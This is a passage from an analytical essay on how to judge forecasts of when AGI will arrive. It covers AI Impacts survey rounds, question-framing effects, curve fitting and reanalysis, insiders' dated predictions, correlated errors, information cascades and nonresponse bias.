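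None of these explanations has been properly tested, because the surveys change the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions all at once. The only possible cause that has been ruled out is the statistical processing. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski tried other curves and other ways of fitting them, and the results barely changed. The gap also appears in the raw answers, where the median respondent gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

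Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives 2073 under his preferred method of averaging. His practical reason is that pooling would stop writers from picking the date they like. Of 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. But neither group gave 2073 as its date, and the pooled figure hides how unstable the answers are, so quoting both dates is safer.

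### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers can ask about a forecaster's curve F(t) in two ways. In a *fixed-probabilities* question, they give a probability and the forecaster supplies the time, as in "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?" In a *fixed-years* question, they give the time and the forecaster supplies the probability, as in "How likely is it within 20 years?" A forecaster with a settled curve would give matching answers to both.

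Researchers' answers depend on the form of the question. In 2023 the organisers randomly assigned half of the respondents to estimate how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and the other half to estimate the probability within fixed numbers of years. Each respondent got the same form throughout the survey. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

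The effect seems to grow for events further in the future. In the 2016 medians published by AI Impacts, respondents to both forms gave a 50% chance that truck driving would be automated within ten years. For surgeons, those who named years put the chance of automation within 50 years at 90%, while those who named probabilities put it at 50%. For the job of AI researcher, the corresponding figures were 50% and 10%.

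Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% implies that it will, which may lead people to give earlier years. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead. This explanation is a guess, though, and nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts. The organisers weight the forms equally. Katja Grace explains in *FAQ* that she and her colleagues kept all the versions in later surveys because the early surveys showed that answers depend on which version is used.

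People who name a year, as Klein's callers did, will probably sound more confident about 2029 than they would if asked for their probability by the end of 2029. An interviewer who wants to know what a forecaster believes should ask for both a year and a probability, point out any conflict between the answers, and let the forecaster reconcile them.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That month Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there". The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

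It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and noted that none is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between steps. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Two people could therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one trusts the puzzles and the other trusts the ten tasks.

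Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces part of the confusion to two separate qualities, the breadth and the strength of a system's abilities. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but weak. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about breadth, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn than today's models do. Ben Goertzel, another early champion, finds that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

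The reference event doesn't require AI to learn efficiently, which is Bach's criterion, or to have original ideas, which is Goertzel's. A payroll system trained on the whole internet that never had an original idea would still count if it did the payroll as well as a clerk for about the same money. An AI system could also be as general as Agüera y Arcas wants but too unreliable to employ. Huang's and Brockman's statements therefore can't settle whether the reference event has happened, and they don't count as forecasts that came true early.

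Giving respondents a definition of AGI may not be enough to ensure that they all predict the same thing. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said such a system already exists, while 24.3% expected one within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some of these researchers must disagree about what current systems can do, but others may disagree only about how wide "a wide range" is.

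## Weighing agreement among people close to AI development

Insiders are people who build the most advanced AI systems, study them full time or advise those who do. They know more about the technology than almost anyone else, but many of them also benefit when others believe that AGI is near. And because they talk to each other a great deal, agreement among twenty of them may be much weaker evidence than it seems.

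### What insiders know and what they want

Insiders' forecasts deserve weight mainly because insiders see systems before the public does. They know how much a new training method improved a model, which experiments failed and how much work their colleagues already leave to AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some of his engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced, according to a transcript of the Forum's podcast, *Radio Davos*. Outsiders could have learned this only from someone at the company.

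Early access to a model helps most with forecasts of the next year or so. To forecast 2029, an insider still has to guess whether progress will continue and whether it will spread to other kinds of work. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared the stage with Amodei and had similar access to unreleased models, but the two disagreed in ways that those models could not settle. Amodei found it very hard to see how human-level AI could take longer than a few years, while Hassabis kept to an earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Hassabis pointed out that code and mathematics are easier to automate partly because one can check the output, whereas a new chemical compound may need a laboratory test. He also thought it much harder to come up with a good question than to answer an existing one.

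Access can also mislead forecasters. *What I Saw Around The Curve*, by the writer and activist Eli Pariser, describes The Curve, a conference of about 350 people in Berkeley, where a senior official from an AI laboratory said that AI now wrote 90% of the code at one of the leading companies. Another participant told Pariser that such coding jobs are rigid and well specified, and that the laboratories know better than anyone how to adapt models to their own needs. On this view, laboratory staff underestimate how hard it will be to use AI as extensively elsewhere, and may expect it to take over other work, such as payroll, sooner than it will.

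In his reply to Klein, Marcus argued that the industry has a financial interest in making people believe AGI is imminent, because it needs to justify its companies' valuations. He thought it had fooled many officials who aren't technical experts. That interest is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says while raising funds, but it applies less to former employees, and it doesn't prove that AGI is not imminent. Managers have a similar motive when recruiting, since a talented researcher may prefer an employer who seems about to build the most important technology in history.

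Self-selection is harder to correct for because it requires no dishonesty. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has little reason to join a company that exists to build it. Some of the agreement among its staff therefore predates their joining and would exist even if they saw nothing unusual once inside.

### Following Demis Hassabis's dates

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has given many interviewers dates for AGI, which he has consistently defined in much the same way, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He sets a high bar, asking whether an AI could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has since proposed an "Einstein Test". A system that passed could probably also do a paralegal's work, though it might cost more than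 a paralegal.

In May 2023, Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that Hassabis thought human-level AI might be just a few years away. The press correctly attributes an estimate of three to five years to him from January 2025. In the transcript published by Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, he says, "I think we're probably three to five years away". Later that year, he told WIRED's The Big Interview that there was "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. His December estimate of "five to ten years" is also a direct quote, from Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He guessed then that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as big as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, or the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

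The reports from 2026 are less consistent. In February, Hassabis told a summit in India that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". Business Today (2026) quoted this but also said he was suggesting AGI by the end of the decade, although five years from February 2026 is 2031. The Shanghai news site The Paper (2026) reported that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and that in June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take a year at most. Between those two statements, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. NDTV shortened this to "just 3-4 years away".

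The estimate of two to three years reported in October comes from a profile in *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. In the text Mint carried as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, the reporter paraphrases the number and quotes Hassabis as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Hassabis presumably gave the reporter a number, but readers can't tell whether he attached a probability or a condition to it. Tom's Guide used the earliest end of the range in its headline, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

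Converting each statement into calendar dates makes them easier to compare.

| Statement | Years away | Dates implied | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 | Early 2028 to early 2030 | "Probably" |
| WIRED, 2025 | 5 to 10 | 2030 to 2035 | "Maybe 50%" |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 | Late 2030 to late 2035 | None |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 | Early 2031 to early 2034 | "Maybe" |
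| April 2026 | Up to 5 | By spring 2031 | Very likely |
| May 2026 | About 4, perhaps 3 | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | None |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | Within a year either way |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |

The Paper called October's forecast his most urgent so far, which is right in terms of years remaining. In calendar terms, it is almost the same as the January 2025 forecast, with the midpoint of the range moving only from January 2029 to April 2029. The change looks dramatic only if one compares the October 2026 forecast with the one from the previous December, as Tom's Guide did.

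His opinion probably changed less in 2025 than the numbers he gave. When the moderator at Davos reminded him of his forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, he answered, "I'm still on the same kind of timeline". Someone with a median of about 2030 might well say "three to five years" when thinking of the most likely dates and "five to ten" when thinking of what could still go wrong. His shift during 2026 looks more like a change of opinion. He told Axios in May that he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Companies already sell agents, so outsiders can judge that evidence themselves.

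Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human understanding or control. He used the foothills image again at Stanford, in the conversation published by McDowell (2026). In the same Axios interview, he said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency, and that this was "partly why I use some of the terms I used", which were "a little bit provocative". He was explaining his wording, and nothing suggests that he invented a date. Still, a speaker who wants people to prepare and is torn between 2029 and 2032 has a reason to mention 2029.

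Actions can be better evidence than interviews because they usually require more sacrifice. In August 2026, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he told staff in a memo that he was doing so because AGI was close, according to Euronext. The move fits a sincere belief in that forecast, but executives change jobs for several reasons at once and choose which to announce, so it adds only a little evidence to what he had already said.

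### Amodei, Altman, Musk and Legg

At a debate in Paris in 2025, Amodei predicted a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. Asked at Davos whether he stood by this, he replied that he didn't think it would "turn out to be that far off". He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next models, which would come faster and be better. He also named parts of this loop that AI can't speed up much, such as chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. His date depends on the loop, so a reader who doubts that AI can greatly speed up AI research has reason not to adopt it.

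In the same answer, Amodei thought models might be six to 12 months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. This prediction is more useful because it concerns one large group of computer jobs and the period it covers ends in January 2027, long before the deadline for the reference event.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less specific. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. This statement gives no date, although people often count it as a forecast, and a company can know how to build something that will take it ten years. NDTV reported that he told the Indian summit in February 2026 that AI could reach "superintelligence" or true AGI-level capabilities within two years. NDTV treats these as one milestone, and "could" is compatible with a probability of 20%.

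Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has given the boldest dates. In 2024, he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years", as quoted by NDTV. In 2026, he wrote on X that AI should be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit. Of all these forecasts, this one is closest to Klein's wording, though it requires superhuman rather than human-level work.

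Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2011 he had already published a forecast centred on 2028, so he can't originally have based it on anything he saw inside a laboratory in the 2020s. His consistency is to his credit, but it means his agreement with newer forecasts is not new evidence from inside the labs.

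Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a longer timeline. NDTV Profit quoted him as saying that AI could take over the remaining work done by humans over the next 10 to 20 years. His forecast may include physical work, which would explain part of the difference. But he also works in a different country, among different colleagues, and a list of insiders drawn only from San Francisco and London would leave him out.

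### Karpathy, LeCun and Marcus's reply to Klein

Some well-informed people think the early dates are wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software team, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He described himself as far more pessimistic than the guests at a typical San Francisco AI party, but optimistic compared with most sceptics. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

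These critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is developing a different kind of AI. Marcus has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he would look prescient if language models stalled. Dismissing every forecast made by someone with a financial or professional stake would leave very few, so it is better to examine the critics' arguments.

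Marcus wrote his reply the day after Klein's episode. Apart from the companies' motives, his main argument was that AI still could not do four things: generalise reliably to cases unlike its training data, reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understand complex sentences. He had listed the same four problems in a 2001 book, and in his view nobody had found a principled solution to any of them since. For Klein to be right, all four would have to be solved within two or three years, which Marcus compared to a miracle. As an example, he cited a study in which one of OpenAI's models failed to multiply numbers of about 20 digits, which any good scientific calculator can do.

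Marcus also listed evidence that Klein and Buchanan had left out, at least some of which Klein's listeners should have heard. OpenAI's Orion project, which was supposed to produce GPT-5, had run late, and the company released the result as GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews. Grok 3 was 15 times the size of its predecessor and, in his view, disappointing. Comments by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen suggested that simply building bigger models was bringing diminishing returns. Some reviewers of Deep Research, the product that had impressed Klein, found it full of errors.

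The omissions weaken Klein's report more than they weaken the forecast. GPT-4.5's disappointing results were evidence about one method, training larger models on more text. By then, developers were already making rapid gains with another method, rewarding models for correct answers that someone can check. Ten months later, Amodei described engineers who had stopped writing code. Marcus knew about the newer models but mainly discussed their mistakes.

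Marcus's four problems are more worrying for the 2029 forecast, but his arithmetic example is the least worrying part. A firm that wants its accounts done doesn't care whether a model multiplies large numbers itself or uses a calculator. Marcus replied to a version of this objection in a footnote, arguing that arithmetic matters as a clean test of generalisation and that a system this unreliable at arithmetic would be unreliable at everything. That conclusion doesn't follow where a tool can do the calculation. It is more plausible for work where no calculator can help, such as deciding whether a contract covers a situation its drafters never imagined.

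Even if Marcus is right about the four problems, "almost zero" is too low. By a crude rule, something that hasn't happened in n years has an m / (n + m + 1) chance of happening in the next m years. For a problem that has been open for 25 years, that gives 3/29, or about 10%, over the next three. The rule ignores how much more money and talent the field has now than it had in 2001. If the four problems are unrelated, the chance of solving them all is about one in 9,000, which is almost zero. If they all come from the same weakness, one discovery could fix them all, and the chance is still about 10%. Marcus gave no reason to think the problems are unrelated, and they appear together in one book as shortcomings of one kind of system, which suggests they are related.

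### Informal polls

Several people and groups have tried to count insiders' views instead of relying on anecdotes. Jurkovic polled his colleagues at METR. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about risks that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, surveyed their guests. Heath's *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* reported a poll of the audience at Cerebral Valley, an AI business conference. The Czech site SMARTmania described interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

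| Poll | Number of answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Not given | Median year for 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023 to be automatable | Before the end of 2030 for more than half |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 published | Year with a 50% chance of AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Middle answer 2033 |
| Cerebral Valley, 2025 | More than 300 | Year in which an expert committee will declare AGI | Most common answer 2030 |
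| Palisade interviews, 2026 | 12 published, of 22 recorded | Open conversation about the risks of superintelligence | No dates reported |

METR sells no AI models, so money is a less likely explanation for its employees' views. Jurkovic warned, however, that his method "wasn't super robust". His best guess was that about 80% of the staff had "sub 2030" medians. That could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, and the difference matters for a claim about 2029. Even if 80% had medians by the end of 2030, the whole staff's average probability for that date could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. People also choose to work at METR because they think measuring AI's abilities is urgent, and few would think so if they expected AGI in 2070.

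The summit's guests, who work on AI catastrophe professionally, gave later dates for AGI than a reader might expect. Only 22% saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Their definition of AGI included physical work, and one respondent said that asking only about computer jobs would have made the date one to three years earlier. If that holds for the group, its median for computer work is between 2030 and 2032, just after the reference event's deadline. Among the 48 who also named a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

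One critic objected that the organisers had picked guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by the most prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about such risks. An organiser accepted that the event selected for shared views but doubted that the memos had swayed many answers, since many guests had probably responded before reading them. A second critic added that the selection affects forecast dates as well as views on risk. People who expect AGI late have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend. Both criticisms imply that the guests' dates are earlier than those of the wider field, yet their median answer was 2033, which makes it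 harder to cite insiders in support of 2029.

The respondents at Cerebral Valley were mostly founders of AI companies, followed by investors. The question referred to a clause in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which an independent committee of experts decides whether AGI exists. Respondents had to predict how a committee whose members had not yet been named would interpret the contract. Heath took the answer as a sign that they had little faith in near-term progress, but conceded that the complexity of the agreement could have affected it. The most common answer, 2030, could also have been a minority view. It would have come first if 25% had chosen it and the rest had scattered their answers over later years.

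Palisade's interviews contain no evidence about when AGI will arrive, although readers could easily mistake them for it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half. Someone could hold either view and still not expect AGI until 2045. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that safety staff are over-represented and that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

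### Why signatures are not forecasts

People sign an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* because they support what it asks for, so the number of signatures is not a count of experts who expect AGI soon. Suppose someone thinks being unprepared for AGI would be a hundred times worse than preparing for AGI that doesn't arrive. She should sign a call for preparation if she thinks the chance of AGI by 2029 is above about 1%. Someone else might put the chance at 70% and refuse to sign because he thinks the proposed policy would help a rival country.

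A letter also gives readers no way to sign against it, so nobody knows what share of them agreed. People who agree on a direction may still disagree about almost everything else. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Altman said he was right, while Irving thought the proposal too weak and told Reuters that companies could simply stop on their own, according to SMARTmania. All three could take part in that debate without giving a date.

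### Shared evidence and information cascades

Even honest and well-informed forecasters can make the same mistakes. Most of them look at the same public charts of model performance and computing power, so if those charts are a poor guide to ordinary office work, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction. They may also share a theory. One participant at The Curve described to Pariser a "general lab belief" that nothing stands in the way of human-level AI, because current methods will keep improving smoothly, new ones will keep arriving and developers will overcome shortages of computing power. People who hold that belief will give similar dates, and those dates will all be too early if the shortages persist.

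Opinions could also spread at The Curve, where laboratory leaders, safety activists, political advisers, lobbyists and journalists met in living-room-sized spaces, sometimes off the record. A researcher, an official and an activist could all adopt the same speaker's forecast. The conference also exposed people to dissent, which counteracts this effect. Sayash Kapoor, one of the first to argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose adoption will meet friction and delay, held a session with *AI 2027*'s lead author about what they agree on. Both thought AI might advance rapidly in the short term, but they disagreed about self-improving AI, which Kapoor's side considers a long way off, if it ever comes. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggested that AI might always be strong at some tasks and weak at others that look equally hard.

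Senior executives, like journalists, report consensus informally. According to NDTV, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that he and Hassabis discuss AGI a lot and that there is "wide consensus" that it is coming "sooner rather than later". The two are probably not fully independent sources, because some of Pichai's opinions may come from Hassabis.

In an *information cascade*, people sensibly follow earlier speakers and so stop contributing what they know themselves. Suppose 21 forecasters each research whether AGI will arrive by 2029, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they vote in secret, the majority will be wrong less than 3% of the time.

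If the forecasters instead announce their answers one after another, the first two might both say yes. The third forecaster's research points to no, but she knows that two equally good researchers disagree with her, so she says yes as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, so 19 people's research has no influence on the result. The first two speakers will both be wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two speakers decide in the same way. The group is therefore wrong about 16% of the time (9/58), and usually sounds unanimous. Real forecasters also exchange reasons, so a listener can notice a weak argument and stop the copying, but not if he hears only the conclusions, as Klein's listeners did.

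### How many opinions twenty sources are worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how much a group's agreement loses when its members make related mistakes. Call the difference between a person's forecast and the true date their error. Suppose there are n people whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. The variance of the group's average forecast is then

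σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m people with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of independent judgments*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about as much as two independent ones. However many forecasts one adds, together they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each person's error is typically six years, the average of 20 independent forecasts will typically be off by 1.3 years, but at ρ = 0.5 it will typically be off by 4.3 years.

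The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the reader takes a simple average. None of these assumptions holds for AI forecasters. Two colleagues at Anthropic surely share more errors with each other than with an economist at a bank. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions, so if insiders tend to give dates that are too early, the reader has to correct for that separately. And it can't be applied to a forecast of "never", because the error of that answer can't be measured in years.

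Nobody knows the correlation ρ for forecasts of AGI. Estimating it would require the same people's forecasts of many similar events, along with the outcomes, and AGI will provide at most one outcome. A correlation measured on other questions, such as the release dates of new models, might not apply to AGI.

We can't infer ρ from the spread of the forecasts either. The expected squared difference between two people's forecasts is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a narrow spread can mean that everyone is accurate or that everyone is making the same mistake. For example, if 20 forecasts have a standard deviation of about three years, we can't tell before the event whether the forecasters have a typical error of three years and no correlation, or a typical error of six years and a correlation of 0.75. Their average is typically off by about eight months in the first case and by more than five years in the second.

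A reader can still use the formula to decide which forecasters to consult next. If ρ is around 0.5, the six people Klein spoke to count as 1.7 independent judgments, and sixty would count as only 2.0. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add one full independent judgment, provided the reader gives that person about a third of the total weight rather than an equal share of 1/61.

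## Reading surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

A well-run survey reaches people who would never have called Klein, including researchers who find the subject of AGI tiresome. To judge how well the organisers did this, a reader needs to know whom they wanted to hear from, how they invited those people, how many of them replied, what exactly they were asked, and how and when the organisers collected and combined the answers. News reports usually mention only the result and the number of respondents.

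A large number of respondents doesn't mean that they resemble the people who didn't reply. Suppose the organisers invite every member of a group and a fraction r replies. If the respondents' average probability of AGI by some date is d percentage points higher than the non-respondents', the survey overstates the whole group's average by

(1 − r) × d.

When d is 10 points, the error is 9 points at a response rate of 10% and 8.5 points at 15%. Slightly raising a low response rate therefore barely reduces the error. Organisers can reduce it more if they keep d small by making sure that people's opinions about AGI don't affect whether they reply.

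### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times. The questions have hardly changed, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are easy to compare. The last two columns show the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, and how far away that date was when the survey was run.

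| Round | Respondents | Venues | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

The date for 2022 comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The later paper on the 2023 round gives it as 2060, a difference too small to matter. All four dates assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL dates are much later.

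The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in little more than a year. But AI Impacts also broadened its survey in 2023, from authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to authors at five conferences and a journal. The jump may therefore partly reflect who was invited rather than a change of mind. Comparing responses from authors at the original two conferences would show whether their expected date moved as far. The population was the same in the last two rounds, and the date still moved five years earlier.

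For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at those six venues in 2023, as Portfolio reports. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for the year before, so its description of the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time can't be right.

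These respondents are experts on AI, but few of them specialise in forecasting it. A doctoral student with one paper on image compression counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Grace reports that in 2023 only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Surveying such a broad group is useful to someone who has heard only from enthusiasts, but it also means that many of the dates are quick guesses, given in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes.

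### Who replies

AI Impacts tries to keep d small. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. That year, 15% of the invited researchers took part. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, so few people left because of the questions. Grace compares this with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had more respondents but a response rate of 4%. She also cites an analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was closer to 10%.

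In the comments under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader was sceptical of any survey that 85% of people ignore, and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks hadn't opened the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had hardly ever thought about such matters gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That is good evidence that the risk figure didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. It is weaker evidence that the forecast dates are unbiased, because researchers can be excited about fast progress without being worried by it, and an invitation about the future of AI progress might well appeal to them.

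The evidence about dates suggests the opposite error, that the combined date is slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than the others. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. AI Impacts gave people who declined in 2024 a link to explain why, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it.

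### From three answers to one curve

Nobody in the survey gave 2047 as the researchers' collective answer. The organisers calculated it, in four steps.

They begin with three points from each respondent. Gavin, an invented researcher, answers in October 2023 that the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in five years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. (These were the median answers among respondents who had to name years.)

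The organisers then draw a smooth curve through or near his points. They use the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. For Gavin, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years work well, giving about 10%, 50% and 88% at his three dates. The curve also supplies probabilities he never stated, such as 13% by the end of 2029.

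Next, they average all the respondents' curves for each year. If three people's curves are at 60%, 5% and 1% at the end of 2029, the combined curve is at 22%. Finally, they find the year when the combined curve crosses 50%.

The combined curve is more useful than the year 2047 for judging the 2029 claim. In the 2023 round, it reached a 10% probability of HLMI in 2027 and, according to Adamczewski, 20% in 2031, so it must have been at roughly 15% by the end of 2029. A journalist who reports only that researchers expect HLMI in 2047 leaves readers thinking the researchers ruled out 2029, when on average they gave HLMI about one chance in seven of arriving by then.

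### What Adamczewski's reanalysis changes

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and questioned each step. The gamma curve can match two points exactly but not always three, and the organisers' measure of the mismatch allows large errors near 0% and 100%. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which raises the odds from 9-to-1 to thousands-to-1. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points. This clearly improves the fit for individual respondents, though the fitting errors had mostly cancelled out in the average.

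He combined the curves by taking their median height in each year instead of the mean, and this choice has a much larger effect. An example with three invented respondents illustrates this.

| | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 60% | 95% |
| Hugo | 5% | 80% |
| Ines | 1% | 20% |
| Mean | 22% | 65% |
| Median | 5% | 80% |

A confident minority raises the mean but not the median in the early years, and a doubtful minority lowers the mean in the later years. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined. It appears even in the raw answers about HLMI within ten years, where the mean was 18% and the median 10%.

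Neither method is simply correct, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that his is the better one. The mean suits a reader who trusts every researcher equally, but it hardly distinguishes a low probability from a tiny one. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, even though the first probability has fallen tenfold. Many forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives 3.2% and 1.0%. That method fails here because so many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single certain answer then determines the result. Averaging the years is worse still. A few enormous answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of HLMI to 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

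Together with his pooling of the HLMI and FAOL answers, this moves the year the combined curve reaches 20% from 2031 to 2048, and the year it reaches 80% from 2110 to 2103. Both curves come from the same answers, but someone who thinks 2029 is too early will prefer the new one and someone who expects AGI soon will prefer the old one, so a reader should check which one a writer has used.

His most useful recommendation is to report how much the researchers disagree. Among those asked for probabilities in 2023, the middle 70% of answers gave HLMI anything from a 0% to a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. Among those asked for years, the middle 70% of answers put the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2073, so at least 15% put it in 2030 or earlier. About half of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question were asked for years, so a journalist could have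 found well over a hundred published researchers who sincerely thought that machines would probably outdo workers at every task by about 2030.

### Missing company researchers and old answers

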